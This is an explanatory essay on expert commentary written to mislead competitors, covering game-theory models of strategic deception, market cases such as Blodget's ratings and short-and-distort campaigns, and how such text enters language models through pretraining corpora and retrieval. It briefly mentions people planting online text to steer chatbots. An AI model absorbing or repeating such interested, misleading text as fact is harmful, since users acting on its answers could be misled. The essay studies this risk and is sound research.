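# What language models learn from expert commentary written to mislead competitors

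## What is misleading expert commentary, and how does it reach a language model?

Misleading expert commentary is public analysis that a skilled practitioner writes to make rivals believe something false or make a mistake. Suppose a fund manager owns many shares in a small drug company and concludes that its main drug will probably fail. She wants to sell, but the price will drop if she sells everything at once. So she writes an article for a financial website arguing that the company is undervalued. Other investors buy, and she sells to them. Weeks later, a web crawler copies the article into a public archive. A language model developer downloads the archive, and the article becomes one of billions of documents from which a model learns to write about drug companies.

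Traders, security specialists and governments sometimes publish such analysis, and language models train on public text and read it when they search the web. The manager is an interested source, meaning an author who gains or loses by what readers come to believe. Interest alone does not make commentary misleading. Investors often talk their book, meaning they publicly praise or attack an asset in which they already hold a position, and they may believe every word they say.

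### Four forms, and some neighbours

The manager has several ways to mislead her rivals. She can lie by writing that she expects the drug to succeed. She can select true facts, such as the company's low debt and its growing sales of older drugs, and let readers infer that all is well. She can withhold relevant knowledge without stating anything false, for example by publishing a survey of the sector that doesn't mention the drug. Or she can tell a truth that she expects rivals to disbelieve. If other funds assume that she always writes to move prices in her own favour, she can write that she is selling because the drug will fail. Rivals who think this is a ploy to buy more shares cheaply will then buy the shares she is selling.

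These forms leave different traces in a body of text. A false statement may contradict other documents, so a reader with enough of them has a chance of catching it. With selection, checking the statements doesn't reveal the error, because the error lies in the inference. If every practitioner withholds the same thing, a model has no document to learn it from. A truth told in order to be disbelieved misleads the suspicious rival but not a credulous reader, one who takes messages at face value whatever the sender's interests. A rule of inverting whatever interested sources write would therefore fail too.

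An analyst who wrongly but sincerely expects the drug to succeed can write the same words as one who wants to mislead competitors. The sincere analyst is not trying to mislead anyone, and the mistakes of many such analysts need not all point the same way. Fiction differs because author and reader both know the story is invented. Advertising and some propaganda can be just as false, but they are aimed at customers or a state's own public rather than competitors. But a security company's report on a new threat can advertise to customers and misdirect attackers in the same paragraph. It counts as misleading commentary here to the extent that its author wrote it for the attackers.

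Misleading expert commentary also differs from attempts to manipulate AI systems. Samuel Greengard's *Communications of the ACM* article "When LLMs Learn to Lie" is mostly about people who plant text online to steer chatbots, whereas the fund manager is trying to mislead other fund managers, not the model.

### Pretraining, finetuning and retrieval

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Billions of internal numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. Training a model means adjusting its weights.

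Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts each token in a huge corpus from the ones before it, and after each batch of text the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical paper on a family of models whose developers released their training data, describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1% of which came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 of the 56 days of work.

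Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The Olmo 3 developers spent most of the remaining nine days on it. They used example answers first, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. Finetuning mostly shapes how a model responds to questions, but it can also add subject matter. For example, when a bank finetunes a model on market commentary, the training adjusts the model's weights to fit that commentary.

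Retrieval involves no training. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web or a database, fetches documents and places them in the model's input with the question. Greengard notes that this helps keep a chatbot's answers current, and that chatbots may "unwittingly ingest and amplify" inaccurate text posted online.

The manager's article can therefore influence a model both through its weights and through its input. Training on the article has a small effect on the weights, mixed with the effects of billions of other pages. The model may be unable to recover who wrote the article or when, and the effect lasts until someone retrains the model. In the input, the article usually arrives whole, often with its byline and date, beside other documents that may disagree with it, and its influence normally ends with the conversation. The web pages in Olmo 3's corpus stop at 31 December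 2024, so an article from 2025 could reach that model only through retrieval.

The two routes may carry different versions of the same article. Gawronsky (2026), in *CCFinance*, studied news pages in Common Crawl and found that the text had changed between captures at 23,779 of the 26,897 addresses that the archive had captured more than once with a usable record of the text. Many of those changes may be trivial, but a correction that an editor adds in March will not reach a model that trained on the February copy.

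### Why predicting a sentence differs from judging it

Pretraining lowers a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and P is the probability that the model gave it after seeing the earlier tokens. No term in the expression measures whether the text is true. If the article reads "the drug will probably win approval", training adjusts the weights to make "approval" more likely after "the drug will probably win", whether or not the drug works.

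A small calculation shows how far prediction and truth can come apart. Let T stand for "the company is sound" and W for "the manager writes that it is sound". Then

P(W) = P(W | T) · P(T) + P(W | not T) · P(not T)

If she praises 95% of the companies whose shares she wants to sell, whether or not they are sound, then P(W) is 0.95 whatever the value of P(T), and her praise doesn't change the probability that a company is sound. A model could then predict her verdicts almost perfectly and learn nothing from them about the companies. Suppose an honest analyst instead praises 90% of sound companies and 10% of unsound ones. If half of all companies are sound, this analyst's verdicts are as hard to predict as a coin toss, but by Bayes' rule their praise raises the probability that a company is sound from 50% to 90%.

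Knowing the truth does help a model predict text wherever the truth affects what people write next. Trial results, court filings and later news all depend on how the drug performed, so a model whose weights encoded the drug's failure would predict those documents better. Pretraining can therefore produce accurate beliefs if the corpus contains enough text that reflects the facts. But it also trains the model to reproduce the manager's praise in the manager's style. Only experiments can settle whether the model states the accurate belief or repeats the praise when a user asks a plain question.

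### What open corpora contain

No known study has counted the misleading expert commentary in a training corpus, because counting it would require knowing the writers' aims. Researchers have counted topics and formats instead. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. They had a large model label a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier to imitate it. Where the large model was confident, the classifier matched its topic labels about 93% of the time and its format labels about 92% of the time. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, applied the same topics to DCLM, a far larger web corpus.

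| Corpus | Finance and business | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample (Wettig and colleagues) | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| The same sample after a filter for educational value | 3.7% | 8.5% |
| The same sample after the DCLM quality filter | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| DCLM, 5.0 trillion tokens (Chen and colleagues) | 6.2% | 12.2% |

In DCLM those shares amount to 310 billion tokens on finance and business and 611 billion on politics. This scheme has no category for computer security. Most pages about it presumably fall under software or software development, which together make up about 5% of the Common Crawl sample. Nobody has reported how much of that 5% is about security. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) roughly estimates that Polish web text is 10% finance and commerce and 28% news, using different categories and a simpler classifier.

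The topic figures overstate the amount of expert commentary, because "finance and business" includes taxes, insurance, credit cards and human resources, and "politics" includes protests and social issues. The format figures narrow the estimate a little. Personal blogs make up 22.9% of the sample, news articles 9.0%, essays, editorials and similar professional writing 6.6%, and press releases and other organisational news 3.4%. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent of each other. If that holds for these categories, blogs, news and essays on finance make up about 3% of the corpus, and those on politics another 3%. It is not known how much of that is expert analysis, or how much of the analysis is misleading. The scheme has no label for motive, and the closest it comes is a note in the definition of organisations' "About" pages that such text "may contain self-promotion".

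Coverage of a single subject can also be much thinner than the average. Gawronsky identified 5.2 million distinct articles in Common Crawl's news archive that name a listed company. He then checked whether at least 50 articles named each company in each year from 2017 to 2025. This was true for 88.7% of company-years among the largest fifth of companies and 5.0% among the smallest fifth. A misleading article about a small drug company may therefore be a good part of everything the archive holds on it, while one about a large bank is among hundreds.

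Developers filter this material for properties other than truth. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and non-English pages, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page by its resemblance to chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and the developers allowed the best-scoring pages to appear up to seven times in the training mix. None of these steps checks whether a page's claims are true, so a clear, well-organised article by an expert who means to mislead would probably score well. This is consistent with the findings of Wettig and colleagues, who examined two quality filters and found that they raised the share of essays and editorials from 6.6% to 13.7% with one and 11.0% with the other.

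The choice of mix can instead reduce the share of political and financial pages. Chen and colleagues searched for the proportions that gave the best results on tests of mathematics, code and question answering, without considering how reliable the pages were. In their full pool, which also includes code and scientific papers, the share of political web pages fell from 9.8% to 3.5%, and that of financial pages from 5.0% to 2.2%.

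All these figures describe corpora that anyone can inspect, but the leading companies do not publish theirs in full. OpenAI reported that filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Disclosure has been poor since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of AI developers, gave them an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and found training data to be among the topics on which they are most opaque. The 2025 edition added indicators and companies, so greater secrecy may not explain the whole drop. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports low scores both for how companies acquire data and for what the data contains.

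New laws have changed this only a little. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that people who hope to hold companies to account may not appreciate how limited such disclosures are. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that California's law asks for high-level summaries and does not expressly require a list of individual works. The developer xAI is challenging even this requirement in a federal appeals court, which had not published a decision by late November 2026. An outsider cannot check whether a given fund manager's article was used to train a given commercial model.

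### The causal chain

For the manager's article to do harm through a language model, six things have to happen in turn.

1. **Incentive.** An expert stands to gain if rivals believe something false.
2. **Text.** The expert publishes analysis that serves this end, or leaves something out of it.
3. **Corpus.** A crawler copies the text and the developer's filters keep it, or a search tool finds it when a user asks a question. A paywall can stop it here.
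4. **Belief.** Training on the text, or its presence in the input, changes the probability that the model assigns to the claim. "Belief" means no more than that.
5. **Answer.** The claim turns up in what the model writes for a user. Finetuning may have taught the model to hedge, or to decline to give investment advice at all.
6. **Action.** The user, or a program that trades on the model's output, does something different as a result.

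Researchers have studied separate steps in the path from an expert's motive to a model's belief. Economists have modelled when people benefit from deceiving others, and specialists in finance, security and politics have collected examples of misleading texts. Corpus studies count documents but don't examine why people wrote them. Machine-learning researchers have planted false statements, usually ones they wrote themselves, in training data to see what a model absorbs, and others have tested how finished models answer, forecast or trade. No known study follows a single deception through all these steps, and a strong result on one step doesn't settle the next. For example, a corpus full of slanted stock tips would do little harm if training averaged the slant away, and a model that absorbed every tip would be harmless if experts seldom had reason to lie in print.

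## When does an expert gain by misleading rivals in public?

An expert can gain from misleading her rivals only if they act on what she publishes, and they have reason not to because they know she is a rival. Economists have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Their models deal with incentive, the first step from an expert's motive to a user's action. They show when an expert would gain from deceiving her rivals, but not how often experts do this.

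### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. A published opinion about a stock comes close, because it takes little effort to write and the author can trade against it the next day. A false statement of fact is further from cheap talk, because it can lead to prosecution for fraud.

Suppose the fund manager with the doubtful drug company has a single rival, and whatever one wins, the other loses. If her article helped him trade better, she would lose exactly what he gained, so she would do better to write something uninformative. He can work this out, so he ignores the article. Neither then has a reason to change strategy, because nothing she writes affects him and he would learn nothing by reading it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is the only outcome when two players' interests are completely opposed,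 so lying achieves nothing.

Most authors and readers share some interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that readers can believe such an author, but only if she is vague. Suppose an analyst knows a stock's true worth on a scale from 0 to 100, and readers consider every value equally likely. She owns some shares and wants readers to estimate the value 10 points too high. Readers can't trust an exact figure from her. If they believed it, she would add 10, and if they subtracted 10 to correct for this, she would add 20.

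Two rough grades can work, though. Suppose she writes "weak" for any stock below 30 and "strong" for any stock above it. Readers then value a weak stock at 15 and a strong one at 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true value is exactly 30, she would like them to believe 40, which lies halfway between 15 and 65, so she doesn't care which grade she gives. At any other value, the honest grade brings readers closer to what she wants. She doesn't exaggerate because calling a weak stock strong would raise their estimate too far. If her bias is b points, the dividing line falls at 50 − 2b. It reaches zero at a bias of 25, and from there on readers should ignore her. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such graded equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

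Rival traders' interests are much more nearly opposed than those of this analyst and her readers. The theory therefore predicts that rival traders ignore one another's public statements and don't bother to lie. Crawford (2019) concedes in *Deceived while Rational* that this prediction is wrong, even where one side's gain is the other's loss: "Yet in the world, deception is common and succeeds".

### Once some readers are credulous

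Crawford's own explanation starts from the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, which suggested an attack on Calais, and then landed in Normandy. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2001, published as an article in 2003) turns a simplified version of this into a game. The table gives the Allies' gains, which equal the Germans' losses.

| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
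|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a (more than 1) | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

An attack on an undefended Calais is worth more than one on an undefended Normandy because it is easier. If both commanders reason perfectly, the Allies must be unpredictable. They attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability, and the Allies gain a/(1 + a) on average. With a = 1.4, the Allies attack Calais 42% of the time and gain 0.58 on average, whatever anyone announces beforehand.

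Crawford then drew each commander from a mixed population. Some Germans are believers, who take the Allied message at face value, and some are inverters, who assume the opposite. The rest are sophisticated, meaning they know the proportions of each type and choose the best response. Some Allied commanders always lie, some always tell the truth, and the rest are sophisticated. The liars and truth-tellers all attack Calais. Liars announce Normandy because they expect the Germans to believe them. Truth-tellers announce Calais, either out of honesty or because they expect the Germans to assume the opposite.

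If believers outnumber inverters, a sophisticated Allied commander does best to lie, and he can do so in two ways. He can announce Normandy and attack Calais, which gains a against each believer but nothing against sophisticated Germans, who defend Calais because most of their opponents attack there. Or he can announce Calais and attack Normandy. This gains only 1 against each believer, but it gains 1 against sophisticated Germans as well. The second lie is better when

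a · (share of believers) + (share of inverters) < 1

If Calais is worth 1.4 times as much as Normandy (a = 1.4) and the Germans are 45% believers, 15% inverters and 40% sophisticated, the Allies gain 0.63 on average by feinting at Normandy and attacking Calais. They gain 0.85 by feinting at Calais and attacking Normandy. If everyone reasoned perfectly, they would gain 0.58. The Allies therefore feint at Calais and attack Normandy, the less valuable target, as they did in 1944.

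Believers bear most of the loss. Suppose 60% of Allied commanders are liars, 20% are truth-tellers and 20% are sophisticated. A believing German then loses 1.04 on average and a sophisticated one 0.20. The sophisticated German defends Calais, knowing that he may be facing the feint, because he would lose more by leaving Calais open. If believers are common enough, the Allies switch to the first lie, and the sophisticated German, who still defends Calais, loses nothing. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* describes these in its abstract as cases in which rational players exploit the others "but are not themselves fooled". When sophisticated players are common on both sides, everyone's average gain or loss is 0.58 again, and even believers are not exploited.

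Likewise, the fund manager doesn't need to fool the best-informed funds if enough other investors believe her article. The funds best able to expose her may also have little reason to do so, since the article costs them little money.

An expert can also mislead rivals by telling the truth. In Luo Guanzhong's novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there, which reveal his true position. Cao Cao recalls the maxim that "a show of force is best where you are weak", takes the fires for a bluff and rides into the ambush. Crawford explains this by counting steps of reasoning. The simplest reader believes a message. A sender one step ahead lies to him, a reader two steps ahead inverts the lie, and a sender three steps ahead tells the truth. Kongming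 reasoned three steps ahead, one more than Cao Cao. A manager does the same when she truthfully announces that she is selling and expects rivals to take it for a trick.

How much an expert gains by misleading rivals depends on how credulous readers are. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, who based it on Henry Blodget, a Wall Street analyst whose private emails contradicted his public ratings. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported it to a receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver earned most by choosing the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver chose a number that was too high by a set amount. When that amount was 2, messages could carry no information in theory, so receivers should have ignored them and chosen 3. Senders did exaggerate, but their messages still rose with the true number, and receivers relied on them more than they should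 have. As Sobel and Crawford's theory predicts, less information got through as the two sides' interests diverged.

These people were new to the game. Crawford grants that players who repeat the same game often enough can learn to play the equilibrium, so professionals who read one another every week may be harder to fool. But public commentary also reaches less practised readers, who may still be fooled.

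### What a reader can still learn

Even a reader who knows that some authors lie can learn from them. Suppose a stock is equally likely to be good or bad, and every author knows which it is. A share h of authors tell the truth and the rest say the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a stock is good after an author writes "buy" is

P(good | "buy") = 0.5h / (0.5h + 0.5(1 − h)) = h

If h is 0.7, the article raises the chance that the stock is good from 50% to 70%, which is worth knowing. If h is 0.5, the chance stays at 50%, so the article is uninformative. If h is 0.3, the chance falls to 30%, and the reader should do the opposite of what the author recommends.

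Readers who start from different beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same article. With h at 0.7, someone who gave the stock only a 20% chance of being good would raise that to 37% and still not buy.

Inverting works only until the liars notice it. Suppose 40% of authors are always honest and 60% always lie. Then h is 0.4, and readers gain by doing the opposite of what they read. The liars can respond by sometimes telling the truth, as Kongming did. Once they do so one time in six, h reaches 0.5, and readers gain nothing by believing or inverting. But if 70% of authors are honest, the other 30% can lie every time, and readers still gain by believing what they read. Experts therefore gain most reliably from lying in a field where most authors are honest.

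The reader also has to know h. The example gives its value, but someone reading about drug companies would have to estimate it, and it may well be different for drug companies than for banks.

### Reputation and the occasional lie

Readers can estimate an author's honesty from her past calls, which gives her a reason to tell the truth. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, showed that this can also give her a reason to lie later. In his model, the reader doesn't know whether the author is a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who tells the truth to build trust until a sufficiently important occasion to lie comes along. Suppose the fund manager is an enemy whose following will earn her another $10 million, and one lie would destroy it. She tells the truth about small positions, so her record makes her look most reliable just before she lies about a position where the lie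 is worth more than $10 million.

In a model where the expert's private information is perfect, one lie can end her relationship with her audience. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) drops that assumption. Honest experts are then sometimes wrong, so the public can't be sure whether a bad call was a mistake or a lie. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that she is dishonest.

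By a rough calculation, a reader could need years to identify an opportunist from her record. Suppose an honest expert's calls are right 75% of the time. An opportunist with equally good information who reverses one call in ten will be right 70% of the time. A reader who starts with even odds between the two needs about 470 of the opportunist's calls, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that she is the liar. At one call a week, that takes about nine years. If the honest expert were never wrong, the first wrong call would identify the opportunist.

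An author guards her reputation only if she cares enough about later profits. Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders* builds on Benabou and Laroque's work and models traders whose orders are too small to move prices, but whose announcements might. A trader who values future profits enough buys a good stock, announces it and gains as others follow. One who values them little would mislead the market every time, so the market ignores him and he can't mislead anyone. Some traders in between are honest when they know something and bluff when they don't. To bluff, they trade at random, announce the trade as if they had inside knowledge, and reverse it once the price has moved. A bluffing trader has no inside knowledge to hide, but he adds confident, unfounded text to the public record.

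Concern for reputation can distort commentary even when the author has no position to protect. An analyst who mainly wants to look well informed may report whatever finding would most impress her readers instead of what she found, and so mislead competitors without meaning to.

### Why more messages may not expose a deceiver

The figure of 470 calls is based on readers eventually seeing how each call turned out. If they never see the outcomes, even unlimited messages may not be enough. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) analyses an author who receives a series of private clues about a single question, such as whether a company is sound, and publishes a message after each. Each clue has a 75% chance of being right. An honest author reports every clue as received, while a malevolent author, who wants readers to choose wrongly, always reports the opposite.

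Suppose the author sends thousands of messages, of which 75% are "sound" and 25% are "unsound". Either the company is sound and the author honest, or the company is unsound and the author malevolent. Both cases produce the same mix of messages, so further messages can't separate them. If the reader began with even odds on the company and a 70% chance that the author is honest, the first "sound" raises the chance that the company is sound to 60%. Thousands more messages average out the noise in the clues and bring that chance to 70%, which equals h. It stays there because the messages reveal nothing about the author's motive.

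Cheng and Hsiaw call this mirroring. They found one other form, mimicking, in which the author wants readers to buy whether or not the company is sound. She ignores her clues and writes "sound" 75% of the time at random, as an honest author would about a sound company. With the same starting beliefs, a record that is 75% "sound" now makes it 77% likely that the company is sound, so praise from a possible promoter is weak evidence. A record that is 75% "unsound" is conclusive evidence that the company is unsound, because only an honest author would have produced it.

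In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, letting readers check the facts doesn't stop either form. Checking takes effort, and too few readers find it worthwhile to change what the author does. Concern for reputation can deter doublespeak, though some kinds of author then only babble. Cheng and Hsiaw also find that someone protecting readers might let an author of doubtful credibility send one message but not an unlimited number, since a long and consistent record persuades more people.

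The result is weaker when the answer eventually becomes public. Once the drug company publishes its trial results, readers can check the manager's article against them, and the difficulty is again telling lies from mistakes. Other questions, such as who was behind a cyberattack, may never get an agreed public answer.

Many independent authors help a reader more than many messages from one author. If 70% of authors are honest, and each has her own clue about the company, about 60% of all the authors will write "sound" when it is sound and 40% when it isn't. A reader who knows that most authors are honest can learn the truth by counting how many write "sound". This requires the authors' motives to be independent as well as their clues. A thousand authors who all hold the same stock are more like one author writing a thousand articles. This matters for language models because a training corpus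 contains many articles and few reliable signs of whose interests lie behind them.

### When competitors tell each other the truth

Competitors can lose by informing one another, but they may also gain, because a rival who understands an idea can improve it and pass the improvement back. Economists have modelled this as a conversation between two firms, A and B, that make similar products. A has an idea that lowers costs. If A explains it truthfully, B has a probability p of thinking of an idea that builds on it. A may then build on B's idea, and so on. If A lies, B has nothing to build on. Each idea is worth a fraction β of the one before. The firms compete for a share θ of their customers, and a firm profits from those customers only if its costs are lower than its rival's.

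Let v be the value of A's latest idea. If A keeps it, A earns v, because it has an advantage with every customer. If A shares it, the advantage with the contested customers disappears, but A can expect more ideas to follow:

(1 − θ) · v · (1 + pβ + (pβ)² + …) = (1 − θ) · v / (1 − pβ)

Sharing pays when its expected payoff is at least v, the payoff from silence, or equivalently when pβ ≥ θ, where θ is the share of customers the firms compete for. Suppose p = 0.5 and β = 0.95. If the firms compete for 10% of their customers, sharing is worth 1.71 times as much as silence, and they talk honestly until one of them runs out of ideas. If they compete for 60%, sharing is worth 0.76 times as much as silence, so A says nothing.

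Even when competition is too strong for honesty, A often stays silent in the model instead of lying. If B's next idea depends on A's last one, either choice ends the useful part of the conversation, and a convincing lie takes some effort to invent. That effort is worthwhile only when B's next idea doesn't depend on A's last one, because A can then mislead B and still receive B's ideas.

Firms also limit how widely they share honest ideas. After the conversation, B can take what it has learned to a third firm, C, but it would have to hand over everything that A and B built together for a chance at one new idea. With the same p and β and 10% of customers contested, B does this only if the conversation produced six ideas or fewer. More capable firms spread their ideas less. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the first conversation produces five ideas on average instead of two, but the average number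 of later conversations falls from 6 to 4.25. The more developed and valuable ideas are, therefore, the fewer people they reach.

This model fits traders less well than firms that improve products, because traders can't build on each other's tips as easily. Traders have a different reason to be honest. An investor who has bought an underpriced stock wants others to notice the mispricing soon, because waiting ties up money and carries risk. Kovbasyuk and Pagano (2014), in *Advertising Arbitrage*, showed that such an investor gains by advertising the opportunity. What she writes is true, though it promotes her own investment. But if she has found several mispriced assets, she does best to advertise one, put more of her money into it, and say nothing about the others.

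Many people also dislike lying, even when they would gain from it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) observes that people lie less, and question one another less, than game theory suggests. It describes listeners as starting with the ordinary meaning of the words and then asking why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### What this predicts for public text

Lies work only if readers believe them, and readers keep believing only while a good part of what they read is true. A corpus of public expert commentary is therefore likely to contain a lot of honest analysis rather than mostly lies. The lies are likely to be concentrated where a single lie gains the expert a lot and is hard to check afterwards.

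Much of the honest analysis is also likely to be half-developed. This extends the conversation model beyond its original setting, because publishing an idea gives it to every competitor at once, and most of them will send nothing back. An author who publishes early gives away little and may get useful replies, but one who waits until the idea has become a profitable method gives away far more for the same replies. We would therefore expect blog posts that raise promising questions about drug trials, but few that set out a working method for predicting the results.

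The most valuable knowledge should then be missing from public text, or at least appear there late. A trader who has already bought a stock has a reason to publish what she knows about it, and a trader whose method has stopped working has little reason to hide it. A model trained on this text might learn a lot about methods that used to make money and positions that their owners wanted others to copy. The delay matters in finance because even a true article about a mispriced stock is of little use once the price has corrected.

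Withholding is also harder to deal with than lying. A reader who estimates h correctly can discount a false article or even learn from it, but can't use that estimate to recover a method that nobody wrote down. Withholding is harder to detect too, because a corpus looks the same whether an expert kept quiet for profit or had nothing to say. If experts regularly published their most profitable methods while still using them, that would be evidence against the prediction, and it would be easier to recognise than withholding.

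## How misleading is published market commentary?

Evidence of deception is better in trading than in most fields because researchers can compare what an author wrote with her trades. Regulators and prosecutors can also obtain private messages, which sometimes reveal what she believed. This evidence concerns how experts' motives affect what they publish, and none of it involves language models.

Prices provide a further test. Suppose an article lifts a share from $100 to $110. If it contained real news worth $10 a share, the price should stay near $110, but if it only excited people, the price should drift back. Economists first remove the effect of the wider market:

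abnormal return = share's return − β × market's return

Here β measures how strongly the share price usually moves with the market. Adding up the abnormal returns after publication shows whether the first jump lasted. The test can give the wrong answer, since the price may fall back after an honest article if readers overreacted, and may stay up for months after a dishonest one if it keeps attracting buyers. A reversal is stronger evidence of deception if the author also traded against her own advice.

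### Ratings that pleased clients

Henry Blodget led research on internet shares at the investment bank Merrill Lynch from 1999 to 2001. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued him in 2003. The SEC's *Complaint* compares his published ratings with his emails.

Merrill gave each share two ratings from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), one for the next twelve months and one for the longer term. A 1 meant an expected rise of more than 20%, and a 2 meant 10–20%. Blodget never gave an internet share a 4 or a 5, and in 1999 and 2000 almost every share he covered had a 1 or a 2.

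| Company | Published rating | Blodget's private comment |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSpace | 1-1 in October 2000 | "piece of junk" (20 October) |
| Internet Capital Group | 2-1 in October 2000 | "Going to 5" (5 October, price $12–15) |
| LifeMinders | 2-1 on 21 December 2000 | "Shame on me/us for giving them any benefit of doubt" (4 December) |
| Excite@Home | 2-2 on 8 March 2001 | "as a standalone business, it's falling apart" (29 January) |

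The published rating on Internet Capital Group meant a predicted gain of 10–20% within a year, but Blodget privately expected the price to fall by about 60%. InfoSpace kept the top rating from January to December 2000, as its price fell from $140 to under $14.

The SEC traced the gap to banking fees. In the year to November 2000, Blodget's team worked on deals that earned Merrill about $115 million. When he began covering an advertising company called GoTo in January 2001, a professional investor asked him what was interesting about it except banking fees. He replied "nothin". On 6 May he told a client that the price was "overdone", yet reports on 22 and 23 May recommended the share as attractive. On 25 May GoTo's managers indicated that they would probably choose another bank to sell the company's new shares. One of Blodget's colleagues drafted a downgrade within hours, and Blodget published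 it on 6 June, the day GoTo announced that it had chosen other banks.

The SEC accused Blodget of fraud only over GoTo, and of breaking industry rules in his reports on six other companies. He settled, so no court tested the evidence. The SEC (2003) announced that regulators had barred him from the industry for life and that he had agreed to pay $4 million.

Blodget favoured companies that paid his employer; he was not trying to trick rival funds. Professional investors who emailed him sometimes got his real opinion, while people who had only the published rating were misled. Bias of this kind is one-sided, which makes it easier to correct than deception of rivals. In June 2000 one of his colleagues called 2-2 "still our lowest rating", so a reader who knew the code could take a 2-2 as a warning. A model that saw enough ratings beside later prices could in principle learn to read them the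 same way. It would have more trouble with a trader who praises a share one month and attacks it the next, depending on what she holds.

### Praise followed by selling

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, and their managers sometimes present their best ideas at public conferences. Patrick Luo, then a doctoral student at Harvard, examined nearly 350 recommendations to buy a share and 40 to bet against one, made at nearly 30 conferences between 2008 and 2013. Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds' Best Ideas?* reported his results in 2018.

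On average, managers reduced a share's weight in their portfolios within the first quarter after recommending it. Recommended shares tended to rise, which would usually have increased their weight if the managers had done nothing, so the managers must have been selling.

Their listeners did not lose money on average. Recommended shares beat the market and the funds' other holdings before and after the conference. Someone who bought a recommended share after the talk while betting against the market could earn about 1% in two days. But most of the outperformance came before the talk, and Luo thinks the later gains probably came from listeners copying the trade. He writes that the shares had been the managers' "best ideas" but were "not likely any longer" to be.

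An innocent explanation is that a manager who thinks a $50 share is worth $80 can sincerely praise the company as the price rises, and should sell as it approaches $80. Luo's data can't distinguish him from a manager who has lost faith in the company and needs buyers. In either case, the listener hears a current recommendation and isn't told that the speaker is about to sell.

A later study that may seem to contradict Luo provides little evidence about whether fund managers' conference recommendations are honest. Researchers at New York University and the investment firm Epsilon analysed the disclosed holdings of almost 1,500 hedge funds from 1999 to 2018. They identified the funds' strongest convictions partly from the size of each position, without checking what managers recommended on stage. According to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds’ Best Ideas No Better Than the Rest of Their Ideas* (2020),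 these convictions beat the market, but by no more than the funds' other holdings, and the researchers concluded that the attention paid to conference picks is misguided. The same article reports that after the investor Bill Ackman attacked Herbalife at a 2013 event, some of the audience bought its shares, behaving like the inverters in Crawford's model.

Company managers also talk at investor conferences, and many of them own shares in their companies. In *The Dark Side of Investor Conferences*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Brian Bushee, Daniel Taylor and Christina Zhu describe their study of more than 122,000 such presentations by nearly 5,400 companies between 2008 and 2016. Companies issued more forecasts and press releases in the ten days before a presentation and fewer just after it. Insiders also sold more shares before it. The announcements raised the share price by 1% on average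 where insiders were selling, and lowered it by 0.13% where they weren't.

In companies that combined good news with insider selling, share prices rose before the conference but, unlike Luo's shares, fell back over the next six months. Insiders who sold avoided an average loss of about $208,000 on trades averaging $1.3 million, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. That is 16% of the shares' value, far more than the 1% that the announcements added. The two figures may cover different groups of companies, but the gap suggests that insiders were also avoiding losses from bad news they had not yet published.

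The study measured how many announcements companies made, how positive they were and when they appeared, but did not test whether they were true. A manager can bring forward three accurate press releases, postpone a fourth and leave investors too optimistic without writing a false sentence. The investors she misleads buy from her but don't compete with her business, so the study is weaker evidence about deception of rivals than Luo's.

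### Attacks by short sellers

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. Buying them back is called covering. She can also buy put options, which gain value when the price falls (call options gain value when it rises). With either method, she can profit within hours if a frightening article pushes the price down.

In *Short and Distort* (2020), Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous articles that attacked medium-sized or large companies between 2010 and 2017. He reports that share prices fell after the articles appeared and then rebounded sharply. He estimates the total mispricing at $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per article. He also found unusual options trading around the articles, which suggests that someone knew when they would appear and expected the rebound.

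Mitts could not see who placed those trades, so he inferred the link between author and trader from timing. His evidence on reputation is more direct. He compared writing styles and found that authors who had lost the market's trust went on to publish under new names, which hid the record readers would need to identify them as liars.

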